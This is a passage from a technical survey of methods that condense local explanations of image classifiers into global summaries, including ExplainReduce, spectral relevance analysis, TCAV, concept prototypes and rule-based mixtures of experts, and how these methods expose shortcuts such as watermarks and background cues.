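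Both kinds of attack produce a success rate on the target model, which is stronger evidence of a weakness than a heat map. But a universal perturbation often looks like meaningless texture, and a developer can't tell from a list of successful attacks which ordinary images will cause trouble. The guess about off-centre digits identifies a kind of ordinary image, and a developer could try to fix the problem by adding shifted digits to the training data and measuring the error rate again.

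## Building a global summary from many local explanations

Full-size photographs are too large for a global surrogate that takes pixels as input, but researchers can still explain single predictions on them. An analyst can therefore explain hundreds of predictions and condense the results into a summary of the whole model. The way the results are condensed determines which of the classifier's behaviours the summary includes, and rare ones are the easiest to lose.

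### Choosing which explanations to show

Submodular pick, LIME's selection procedure, is for a user who has time to read only $B$ explanations. It first explains every input in a dataset and arranges the results in a matrix $W$, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute value of feature $j$'s coefficient in the explanation of input $i$. Each feature gets an overall importance $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$, so a word that matters in many posts outranks one that matters equally in a single post. The procedure then looks for a set $V$ of $B$ inputs that maximises

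$$c(V) = \sum_{j \in F(V)} I_j,$$

where $F(V)$ contains every feature with a non-zero weight in at least one of the chosen explanations. A feature counts only once, so a second explanation with the same words adds nothing. The program builds the set greedily, repeatedly adding the explanation that raises $c$ the most.

LIME's developers tested submodular pick on the classifier that sorted posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". They trained a second version without many of the misleading words. It was about 5 percentage points less accurate than the original on held-out posts but about 12 points more accurate on web pages. Online workers then compared explanations from the two versions, for at most six posts, and chose the version they expected to do better in the real world. They were right much more often when submodular pick had selected the posts than when the posts were selected at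 random.

In another experiment, workers with no training in machine learning marked words to delete from the worse version. Over three rounds, they removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random selection, and the classifiers retrained after submodular pick did better on the web pages. This is good evidence that careful selection helps people find shortcuts in text. Computing $I_j$ for images would require a property that can be compared across patches from different photographs, such as a colour histogram, and LIME's developers left that to future work.

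Guo and colleagues object that a few examples don't describe the target model's full mapping from inputs to outputs. For example, if the model is $x_1x_2$, LIME's explanation of the input (+1, +1) gives weight to both features, so that explanation alone maximizes the coverage $c$. Submodular pick then chooses the second explanation arbitrarily, and the user might never see an input where the effect of $x_1$ is reversed. Submodular pick also doesn't specify which of the $B$ explanations applies to an input outside the selection.

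### Turning local models into a surrogate

GLocalX (Setzu et al., 2021) merges local explanations into one model that can classify new inputs. The local explanations are rules such as "if the applicant is a clerk aged 25 or under with an income of at most 900, refuse the loan". A local method called LORE finds each rule by generating inputs near the one being explained, labelling them with the target model and fitting a decision tree. GLocalX might then merge two rules that differ only slightly in the age limit. It is limited to rules and to classification. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) reports that GLocalX had similar fidelity to the paper's own method but took hundreds or thousands of seconds rather than a few.

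Their method, ExplainReduce, keeps a few of the local models unchanged and drops the rest. It needs $m$ local models $g_1, \dots, g_m$ that can each predict an output for any input, and $n$ inputs with the target model's outputs $\hat{y}_j$. It applies every local model to every input and stores the losses in a matrix,

$$L_{ij} = \ell(g_i(x_j), \hat{y}_j).$$

Each row shows how well one local model works beyond the input it explains. The coverage of a set $S$ of local models is the share of inputs that at least one of them fits to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

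$$C(S, \varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\Big\{\,j : \min_{i \in S} L_{ij} \le \varepsilon \Big\}\Big|.$$

Suppose there are four items and three local models with these losses, and the tolerance is 1.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Model 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 50% |
| Model 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

If we can keep only two models, models 1 and 3 together cover every item, while any pair that includes model 2 covers only three. Checking every possible set is easy here, but there are about 255 billion ways to choose five models from 500. ExplainReduce therefore uses a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the model that raises coverage the most until it has $k$ models. In the example, all three models tie for the first pick. Starting with model 1 or 3 leads to full coverage, but starting with model 2 leads to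 only 75%, because either remaining model adds just one item.

With two picks, the greedy algorithm can't do worse than 75% of the best possible coverage. To see why, let $C^*$ be the coverage of the best set of $k$ models. At any stage, adding that whole set would close the gap between the current coverage and $C^*$, so at least one of its $k$ members must close at least $1/k$ of the gap. The greedy pick closes at least as much. After $k$ picks, the gap is therefore at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of $C^*$, which guarantees a coverage of at least

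$$\Big(1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Big)^k\Big)\,C^*.$$

The guaranteed fraction is 75% for two picks and 67% for five, and never falls below $1 - 1/e$, about 63%. Submodular pick's guarantee follows from the same argument. In Seppäläinen and colleagues' experiments, the greedy sets came close to the optimum.

The algorithm can also minimise the average loss when each item is assigned to its best model. In the example, this loss is 0 for models 1 and 3 and 2.25 for models 1 and 2. A balanced version gives equal weight to coverage and to the reduction in loss, and Seppäläinen and colleagues found it to be the best compromise.

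### Results with five local models

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce on twelve data tables, six for classification and six for predicting quantities. The tables had between 2,059 and 266,421 rows and at most 57 columns. The target models included neural networks, random forests and boosted trees, and the local explanations came from several methods, including LIME and SHAP.

For a new item, they use the local model assigned to the closest training item. With this simple gate, the test results don't depend on knowing the target's output, unlike the errors Guo and colleagues reported for their mixture. On most of the datasets, five local models chosen from about 500 matched or exceeded the test fidelity of the full set, and adding more made little difference. A small set can beat the full one probably because the selection favours models that fit many items and drops those that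 fit few besides their own.

The selected models also made sense where the right answer was at least partly known. On artificial data with four clusters, each with its own linear rule, ExplainReduce recovered rules close to the true ones and assigned most test items to the correct rule. For a random forest that distinguished particle jets produced by quarks from those produced by gluons, the four selected models agreed with physical theory, for instance in treating wide jets as more likely to come from gluons.

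The results are less favourable for the Adult dataset, where the target model is a neural network that uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. A single linear model of the network had better test fidelity than even the full set of local explanations. It covered only about 60% of the items, but the coverage measure favours larger sets because it uses whichever model in the set is closest to the target's output. An analyst should therefore try a single surrogate before condensing hundreds of local ones.

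Selecting for coverage can also hide weaknesses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 predictions depend on a watermark, and only the explanations of those 20 predictions fit them. Adding one of these explanations raises coverage by at most two percentage points, so the algorithm will first pick explanations that cover more predictions. Any predictions left uncovered are therefore a good place to look for faults. Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest treating a new item as a possible outlier if none of the selected explanations fits it.

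None of the twelve datasets contains images. LIME explains a photograph in terms of patches of that photograph, so the explanation can't predict the classifier's output for another photograph, and most of the loss matrix would be empty. Methods for photographs instead look for similarities between the explanations.

### Clustering heat maps

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) grouped heat maps to find the different strategies a classifier uses for one class. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The paper's method, spectral relevance analysis, has five steps.

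1. Compute a relevance map for every image of the class with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the classifier's output among the pixels. LRP works backwards from the output, and each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same size, such as 20 by 20.
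3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it. Record the links in a matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if they don't.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of $D - A$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually have some links between them, so a few eigenvalues are close to zero and then there is a jump.
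5. Sort the maps into groups with a standard clustering algorithm and have a person inspect each group.

For example, four maps that form two separate pairs have eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second one indicates two groups. If a weak link with a value of 0.1 connects the pairs, the second eigenvalue rises only to about 0.1, so the jump is still obvious. (In their experiments, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of $D - A$, which lets an analyst compare classes with different numbers of images.)

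They applied the method to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics about small patches of an image and feeds them to a linear model. The other was a deep neural network. The two were about equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 80.5% and 81.6%, respectively.

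The Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse images formed four clusters. In one, relevance was mostly on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other surroundings typical of horse riding. In the other two, one for portrait and one for landscape images, it was on a source tag, a small copyright notice near the bottom of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse images had this tag. The deep network's maps for the same images formed a single connected group.

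Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, and it classified a sports car as a horse when they added the tag to the car's picture. Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's output.

They also compared horse photographs with and without the tag across the test set, and the Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged ones. The tagged photographs come from the same website, so something else they share could explain the difference. The edits rule out that explanation for the edited pictures, and the comparison suggests that the tag also affected many other photographs. Together, the edits and the comparison are strong evidence that the classifier relied on the tag.

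The horse result is weaker evidence that clustering can discover unknown shortcuts, because the researchers had already noticed the tag while inspecting individual heat maps. The deep network's strategy for aeroplanes is a better example, because they had missed it when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For an aeroplane in flight, this often added plain blue strips. In one cluster of aeroplane images, relevance was concentrated on these strips.

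To test this, the researchers tried five other ways of making the photographs square, and all of them lowered the average aeroplane score. Padding with random noise lowered it the most, and sky-blue padding the least. On photographs without aeroplanes, sky-blue padding raised the score. The tests confirm that the network used the padding, but they don't show how many mistakes the padding causes, because the researchers report changes in the score rather than the label.

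### Grouping by what the network detects

The source tag produced two clusters because its position differs between portrait and landscape images. Hinns and Martens (2025) argue in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that this is a general problem with clustering heat maps. If a watermark appeared in different corners, the method would probably return a separate cluster for each corner.

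One solution is to describe each prediction by the visual features that the network detected, wherever they were in the image. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, do this in their prototypical concept-based explanations. A layer of a convolutional network has many channels, each of which responds to some pattern, such as feathers or the colour red. Dreyer and colleagues run LRP back to one layer and total the relevance in each channel. Every prediction then has a vector $\boldsymbol{\nu}$ with one number per channel. For each class $k$, they fit a mixture of Gaussians to the vectors of the training images:

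$$p^k(\boldsymbol{\nu}) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, N(\boldsymbol{\nu} \mid \boldsymbol{\mu}_i^k, \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_i^k).$$

Each component here is a cluster of similar explanations, rather than a linear model of the target's output as in DMM-MEN. The cluster has weight $\lambda_i^k$, mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}_i^k$ and covariance $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_i^k$. The mean is a prototype, which a person can study by looking at the closest training image and at examples of what its most relevant channels detect.

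For a new prediction, a low value of $p^k(\boldsymbol{\nu})$ indicates that the network is using its features in an unusual way for that class. The difference $\boldsymbol{\nu} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_i^k$ shows which features it uses more or less than usual. For one picture of a flamingo, the network relied more on water and less on red than in the prototype.

Dreyer and colleagues found that, in networks trained on ImageNet, the most relevant concept in the prototype for "carton" was a grey Chinese watermark that covers the whole image. A cluster of training images far from the prototype showed cats sitting in cartons, and in these images cat features increased the network's confidence in "carton". A search for unusual predictions would find the cats but not the watermark, because relying on the watermark is normal for this class.

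Other prototypes revealed errors in the training labels, such as tigers labelled "tiger cat" and buses labelled "passenger car", which in ImageNet means a railway carriage. Others suggested that the classifier was probably using further shortcuts, such as recognising dogs by tennis balls and white wolves by fences.

The main text doesn't report adding the watermark to other pictures or removing it from cartons, so the carton shortcut has less support than the source-tag one. There is some evidence from outside the training data that blur is a shortcut for "Windsor tie". Many training images of that class have a low resolution, and blur was among its relevant concepts. When a network labelled a blurry picture from an unrelated dataset "Windsor tie", blur was the most relevant concept. This is only one picture, and blurring a few hundred others would show how common the error is.

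The prototypes separate related classes. Dreyer and colleagues took groups of eight similar animal classes, such as different cats, and assigned held-out predictions to the most likely prototype. With LRP relevance, which measures how much the network uses each pattern, the assigned prototype matched the right class 56% to 71% of the time, depending on the network, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. With the channels' activations, which show only how strongly each pattern is present, it did so 25% to 42% of the time.

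Fitting the prototypes takes a lot of data. The last convolutional layer of VGG16, one of the networks they tested, has 512 channels, while ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class. With five prototypes per class, each would have about 260 images, too few to estimate a full 512-by-512 covariance matrix without further assumptions. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the covariance estimates become unstable when data are scarce, and rare strategies have the fewest images.

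### Averaging over named parts of the image

Hinns and Martens avoid the problem of position by giving the parts of each image names. Their Segment Attribution Tables combine a heat map from any local method with the output of a segmentation model, which outlines regions such as "eyes" or "watermark". For each region $M$, they average the heat map's values $A_p$ over its pixels:

$$\bar{a}_M = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M} A_p.$$

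They take the absolute value of this average, then combine the results across images for regions with the same name. Unlike LIME's patches, named regions can be compared between photographs.

When a region is missing from some images, those images can either count as zero in the region's average or be left out of it. In the following invented example, the choice reverses the ranking.

| Region | Images that contain it | Average where present | Average over all 100 images |
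|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 15 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| Eyes | 90 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

The third column is more useful for finding a rare shortcut, because the last column makes the watermark look unimportant. Hinns and Martens report both kinds of result for this reason.

They tested the tables on networks that had learned a known shortcut. They trained these networks to distinguish horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures, varying the share between training sets. The tables showed a strong influence of the watermark once 15% of the zebra pictures had one. The networks' accuracy on clean and watermarked test pictures remained similar until the share passed 25%. By the time accuracy on clean pictures had fallen to 50%, the networks classified a picture as a zebra only if it had the watermark.

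This suggests that heat maps can reveal a shortcut before it affects accuracy, with two reservations. The networks that relied entirely on the watermark scored 100% on the watermarked test set, so only its zebras must have had watermarks. Adding watermarks to the horses, like adding the source tag to the car, might have exposed the shortcut just as early. The researchers also calculated the tables on the fully watermarked test set, but someone examining an ordinary collection would have far fewer watermarked pictures.

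The test also doesn't show that the tables can find an unknown shortcut. The researchers gave the segmentation model a list of 12 names that included "watermark". Without that name, the watermark wouldn't have had its own row. For their ImageNet examples, ChatGPT suggested the names and the researchers edited them. An analyst can let the segmentation model choose its own regions, but the model may miss objects or give them the wrong names.

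A second experiment used photographs of people doing six activities, each with a typical background in the training data, such as rock walls for climbing. Hinns and Martens compared a network trained on these photographs with one whose training data included more varied backgrounds. The second network's heat maps gave more importance to the person for climbing, diving and fishing. But "person" was the top region in only one of the six tables, so even the less biased network seemed to depend heavily on backgrounds.

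### Errors that condensing doesn't remove

Combining many local explanations can cancel out random variation, such as the differences between repeated runs of LIME on the same input, but it can't correct an error that all the explanations share. In Amoukou and Brunel's example, SHAP assigns importance to features that the model doesn't use. If it did the same on hundreds of images, the explanations would form a cluster that suggested a strategy the classifier doesn't use.

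The choice of local method also affects which strategies a summary can include. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied neural networks as they learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. Later in training, the networks began to dig tunnels through the sides of the wall, and LRP maps showed relevance moving to the tunnels. Gradient maps, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, gave the tunnels no weight, so no method of clustering those maps could have recovered the tunnel strategy.

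Agreement between local methods is reassuring only if it doesn't come from the condensing step. Hinns and Martens compared six methods on 100 photographs of chihuahuas, and the rankings of regions largely agreed. They warn that this agreement can be misleading because all six rankings used the same segmentation and placed missing regions last. Regions that the segmentation model often detected therefore tended to rank high whatever the heat maps showed.

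Stability has a similar problem, because a summary can be stable when it leaves out the differences that matter. Dreyer and colleagues fitted five prototypes per class to different subsets of the data and measured how similar the matching prototypes were. For LRP relevance, the average cosine similarity was between 0.91 and 0.96, where 1 means that two prototypes point in the same direction. Activations mostly scored higher, at 0.93 to 0.99, even though they were much worse at separating related classes. Using more prototypes made the description more detailed but less stable.

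A person still has to decide how many groups to look at, what the images in each group have in common, and whether the classifier should use that feature. The last decision can be difficult. For example, the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them, which works for most photographs of boats, but it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Whether this is a serious weakness depends on where someone plans to use the classifier.

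It is also easy to choose the wrong feature. Both PASCAL VOC classifiers recognised horses better in photographs with hurdles, but according to the relevance maps, only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles. Comparing recognition rates alone would suggest that both did. The deep network's relevance was on the horses, often photographed from the front in mid-jump, and on the riders' knees. Painting out the hurdles and rerunning both classifiers would directly test this interpretation of the maps.

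## Summaries in terms of concepts for full-size photographs

A pixel position has no fixed meaning even in images of digits, and the problem is worse in full-size photographs, where a zebra can appear anywhere and at any size. More data and computing power might let Guo and colleagues fit their mixture model to ImageNet, but a summary in terms of pixel positions would still explain the classifier poorly.

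If an image has vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately white (+1) and black (−1), moving the stripes sideways by one pixel swaps the two colours. A linear model of the pixels, whatever its weights, gives the two images scores that average to its score for a plain grey image (every pixel 0). It can't score both striped images above grey, so no set of pixel weights can express "striped".

A concept is a property that a person can name, such as "striped" or "has a beak", and it can appear anywhere in the image. The simplest way to get a vocabulary of concepts is to have people label images with them. CUB-200, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, comes with 312 labels for features such as leg colour and belly pattern. These labels describe the birds, but a global explanation also has to connect them to what the classifier does.

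### Concepts as directions inside a network

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method of looking for a concept in a network's internal activations.

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, and a set of random pictures. Thirty pictures of the concept can be enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations $f_l(x)$ at one layer $l$.
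3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector perpendicular to its boundary, $\mathbf{v}_C$, points towards the concept.
4. For every image of class $k$, compute the sensitivity $S(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot \mathbf{v}_C$. This is how fast the logit for class $k$ rises as the activations move towards the concept.
5. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive.
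6. Repeat with other random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard the concept unless its score differs significantly from 0.5.

The last step is necessary because any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. For one layer of GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, this step removed a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class.

The score uses only the sign of the sensitivity, so it can miss interactions. If a class's logit is the product $a_1a_2$ of two concepts' activations, as in the $x_1x_2$ example, the sensitivity to the first concept is $a_2$. When $a_2$ is +1 for half of the class's images and −1 for the rest, the score is 0.5, so the concept fails the significance test even though it strongly affects the logit for every image.

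Kim and colleagues found high TCAV scores for "red" in fire engines, "arms" in dumbbells and "female" in aprons. The last two suggest shortcuts, but TCAV scores don't measure how often the network makes mistakes. That would require a separate test, such as counting how often the network misses an apron on a man.

TCAV's developers tested it on four networks trained on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different share of the captions replaced by random words for each network. They then ran each network on photographs without captions, where accuracy stays high only if the network uses the picture itself. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers followed these results closely. Fifty people shown heat maps from the same kind of network correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. This is good evidence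 that TCAV can check a suspected shortcut, though the researchers knew both candidates, the picture and the caption, in advance.

They also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network often gave grade 2 to eyes that should have been grade 1. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with higher grades, and a doctor said she would like to tell the network to give it less weight. The explanation fits the error, but the researchers didn't report changing the network to see whether the error went away.

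*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) combines TCAV with integrated gradients, which adds up a network's gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. It reports that the combination matched ground truth better than plain TCAV did and also explains single predictions.

### Features learned without labels

TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without being given any. It takes an activation vector $\mathbf{a}$ and computes

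$$\mathbf{z} = \text{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}} = W_d\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_d,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\|\mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j$. The vector $\mathbf{z}$ usually has many more entries than $\mathbf{a}$, but the penalty keeps most of them at zero for any one image. Each entry is a feature, and its column in $W_d$ is a direction in the network's activations, like a concept activation vector.

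The features have no names, so an analyst usually looks at the image patches that activate a feature most and guesses what they have in common. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) criticises this practice for relying on correlation. The problem is worse in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and exchange information between them from the earliest layers. Two features in the paper, named "Despair" and "Yawning animal", were active in several distant parts of an image. The patch with the highest activation may therefore not show what caused it. The paper instead labels each activation vector with the area of the image that influenced it.

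This gives the analyst better evidence for what to name the feature, but doesn't show that the classifier depends on it. The analyst can test that by subtracting $z_j$ times the feature's column from the activations, running the rest of the network and seeing which predictions change.

### Route, Interpret, Repeat

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, used concepts to build a mixture of interpretable models for full-size photographs. They assumed that a classifier contains several simple models, each suited to some of the images, and extracted these "experts" one at a time. The method, called "route, interpret and repeat", begins by splitting the target model $f^0$ into a part $\Phi$, which turns an image into a list of numbers (its embedding), and a part $h^0$, which turns the embedding into class scores.

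1. **Project.** Learn a function that predicts the image's concept values $\mathbf{c}$ from its embedding. If the dataset has concept labels, train the function on them. Otherwise, find a direction $\mathbf{q}_i$ for each concept with a linear classifier, as in TCAV, and use $c_i = \langle\Phi(\mathbf{x}), \mathbf{q}_i\rangle/\|\mathbf{q}_i\|^2$. Drop any concept whose predictions score below 70% on validation data.
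2. **Route.** A small neural network $\pi^1$, the selector, turns $\mathbf{c}$ into a number between 0 and 1. If this is at least 0.5, the image goes to the first expert. Otherwise, it goes to a residual network.
3. **Interpret.** The expert $g^1$ predicts the class from $\mathbf{c}$ alone. It learns mainly to imitate the target model on the images it receives, with a small weight on the true labels.
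4. **Repeat.** Train a new final part $h^1$, on the same embedding, to approximate the difference $f^0 - g^1$ on the images the expert didn't take. The result is the target for the next selector and expert.

The selector and the expert train together. In the first round, they minimise

$$\frac{\sum_j \pi(\mathbf{c}_j)\,\ell\big(f(\mathbf{x}_j), g(\mathbf{c}_j)\big)}{\sum_j \pi(\mathbf{c}_j)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\pi(\mathbf{c}_j) \ge \tau,$$

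where $\ell$ measures how far the expert is from the target model on one of the $m$ training images. In later rounds, each loss is also multiplied by the probability that all the earlier selectors passed the image on.

The coverage parameter $\tau$ stops the selector from choosing only the easiest images. Suppose an expert's losses on five images are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.5. Without the constraint, the selector could send the expert only the first image, for an average loss of 0.1. With $\tau = 0.6$, it has to send at least three, and the lowest possible average loss is 0.13. Sending all five would raise the average to 0.56. For birds, Ghosh and colleagues used six experts and set $\tau$ to 0.2 for each. For X-rays with fluid around the lungs (effusion), they used three experts, with $\tau$ set to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.15.

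The selector is a gate, which Guo and colleagues' mixture lacks, and its only input is the concepts predicted from the image. Because the selector is a neural network, the rules explain what an expert does with an image but not why the image went to that expert. To find out why, an analyst could fit a small decision tree to the selector's choices.

Each expert gives every concept an attention weight for each class. To write a rule for an image, the program adds concepts one at a time, starting with the highest-weighted, until the expert predicts the same class as it does with all the concepts. It then joins the rules for different images with "or". For the bay-breasted warbler, a solid belly pattern appeared only in the first expert's rules, a multicoloured back only in the second's and grey legs only in the fourth's. A single rule-based model used the same concepts for every bird of the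 species.

The rules aren't always short. When the target model was a ResNet-101, one expert needed about 80 concepts on average to classify a rhinoceros auklet correctly, while the corresponding expert for a vision transformer (ViT) needed about six.

### How much the experts cover

Ghosh and colleagues kept adding experts until these covered at least 90% of the images or the residual network's accuracy fell below 70%. The table gives accuracy for birds and for AwA2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. For the medical images, it gives AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random positive image above a random negative one.

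| Images and target model | Target model | Experts only | Share left to the residual | Experts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-101 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 10% | 0.84 |
| Birds, ViT | 0.92 | 0.91 | 5% | 0.90 |
| Animals, ResNet-101 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 9% | 0.86 |
| Animals, ViT | 0.99 | 0.97 | 6% | 0.94 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 10% | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions (SIIM-ISIC) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 6% | 0.82 |
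| Effusion in chest X-rays | 0.91 | 0.87 | 2% | 0.86 |

The experts come close to the target model's accuracy, but they don't classify the hardest images. If their 0.86 in the first row covers only the images they classified, the residual network was right on about 66% of the rest, with an uncertainty of ten points either way from rounding. A single rule-based model that classified every bird reached 0.80. Adding a correction network raised its accuracy to 0.85, slightly above the 0.84 for the experts and residual network together. The main advantage of using several experts is therefore that readable rules account for more of the predictions.

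The original target model also did badly on the images left at the end. A developer can use the residual to collect difficult images, although it does not describe what they have in common.

These figures are accuracies, so they don't show whether the experts share the target model's errors. Ghosh and colleagues also set the ten most important concepts to zero, which lowered the accuracy of the ViT-based bird experts by 53%. The drops for two single-model baselines were 28% and 42%. This test changes the experts' inputs and measures their accuracy, so it doesn't show that the target model relies on those concepts.

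### Finding and removing a shortcut

To test whether the rules reveal a shortcut, Ghosh and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset that places birds from CUB-200 on new backgrounds. The training set mostly shows land birds in front of forest or bamboo and water birds in front of oceans or lakes. A ResNet-50 trained to distinguish the two kinds learned to use the background. It correctly classified 96% of water birds on water but only 67% of those on land. The rule for one water bird that it misclassified as a land bird included the concept "forest".

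They then fine-tuned the network with metadata normalisation, which uses regression to estimate and remove the part of each internal feature that the background accounts for. New experts extracted from the fine-tuned network classified between 89% and 91% of water birds correctly on both backgrounds, and the displayed rules no longer included the background.

The improvement on water birds in front of land is stronger evidence that the repair worked than the absence of background concepts from the new rules. After fine-tuning, the network's embedding no longer predicted these concepts with 70% accuracy, so the first step of the method dropped them. The new rules therefore couldn't have included "forest" even if the network still used it a little.

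Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared the repair with other methods in *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 97.0% but only 63.7% on the worst group, meaning the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. The fine-tuned network reached 95.0% on average and 94.4% on the worst group. GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, reached 91.8% and 90.6%. The reported accuracies for the experts extracted from the fine-tuned network are 91.0% on average and 93.7% on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy can't exceed the average over the same images, so these two figures must come from different images or contain an error.

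The experiment shows that rules can identify a shortcut and lead to an effective repair, but not that they can find one the researchers don't already know about, because the researchers had created this shortcut and put "forest" in the vocabulary. They could also have found it by comparing accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

### Formulas over the objects in a scene

In scenes such as bedrooms and streets, the objects can serve as concepts. *Global Explanations for Image Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Vasu and Tadepalli, 2024) proposes explaining a network's classification of a scene by sets of relevant objects. *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) turns these sets into formulas of the form "class if (A and B) or (C and D)".

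They start from a photograph in which the objects have been outlined and labelled. For a set of objects $S$, they blur everything else and run the classifier on the result, $x_S$. The set is sufficient for class $y$ if

$$f_y(x_S) \ge 0.95\, f_y(x),$$

and minimal if no smaller set within it is also sufficient. The program begins with a fully blurred image and reveals one object at a time. It records each set that passes the test, and keeps the three best sets that fail so that it can add to them. One photograph often has several minimal sets.

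The program summarises a class by picking sets greedily, as ExplainReduce does with local models, until the sets cover every photograph. The most common sets for bedrooms were as follows.

| Objects that are enough together | Share of bedroom photographs |
|---|---|
| Bed | 26% |
| Wall and bed | 25% |
| Wall and background | 7% |
| Wall and sofa | 5% |
| Wall | 4% |
| Wall, floor and bed | 3% |

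In ordinary logic, "bed, or wall and bed" reduces to "bed". Here the second row adds information, because in the photographs it covers, the bed alone wasn't enough. This also means the formula isn't a surrogate for the classifier. Nearly every indoor photograph contains a wall and so satisfies the formula for "bedroom". The row for walls is still a useful lead, since the classifier might call other rooms bedrooms because of their walls. One could check this by running the classifier on photographs of kitchens and offices with everything but the walls blurred.

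Vasu and colleagues also built a surrogate for the classifier, an ordered list of rules for all classes in which the first matching rule decides the class. They tested it on the convolutional network VGG-19 and on a ViT. On the ten largest scene classes in the ADE20K dataset, it matched 73.5% of VGG-19's decisions and 75.7% of the ViT's. On Pascal-Parts, where the concepts are parts of objects, it matched 50.3% and 53.5%.

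They divide 75.7% by the classifiers' accuracy of about 90% and conclude that the list explains about 85% of the ViT's behaviour. But the 75.7% already measures agreement with the ViT's own decisions, so there is no reason to divide it by accuracy. The list fails to match about a quarter of those decisions.

The formulas also assume monotonicity, meaning that revealing more objects never lowers the class score. According to *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), this is the most important assumption that makes logic-based explanations computable. It doesn't always hold for these classifiers. When Vasu and colleagues revealed only one minimal set, the ViT's score on ADE20K averaged 103% of its score for the whole photograph, so some of the blurred objects must have been lowering it. The formulas have no way to write "bed and no sofa", so they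 can't express that a sofa makes the classifier miss a bedroom.

As in other removal tests, the results also depend on what replaces the removed parts. For example, a blurred bed may still look like a bed. Vasu and colleagues plan to replace blurring with a generative model that erases objects.

Labelling objects takes a lot of work. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) reduces this work by labelling parts in a few photographs and transferring the labels to similar ones, using a network's features to match regions. The transferred labels were right for 84% of regions on average across 158 classes, so some rules will name the wrong part. *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VisionLogic, which starts from neurons in the network's last layer instead of labelled parts.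 It turns the neurons into true-or-false statements, uses causal tests to tie these to visual concepts, and combines them into rules for each class.

### Asking questions in plain language

A faithful formula can have too many clauses to read, and a user often wants to know only one thing, such as whether the classifier relies on snow to recognise wolves. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) stores the minimal sets for individual photographs in a database and lets users question it in English. A language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, translates each question into SQL, the standard language for database queries. The program checks and runs the query, a second language model puts the result into words, and the user also sees supporting photographs.

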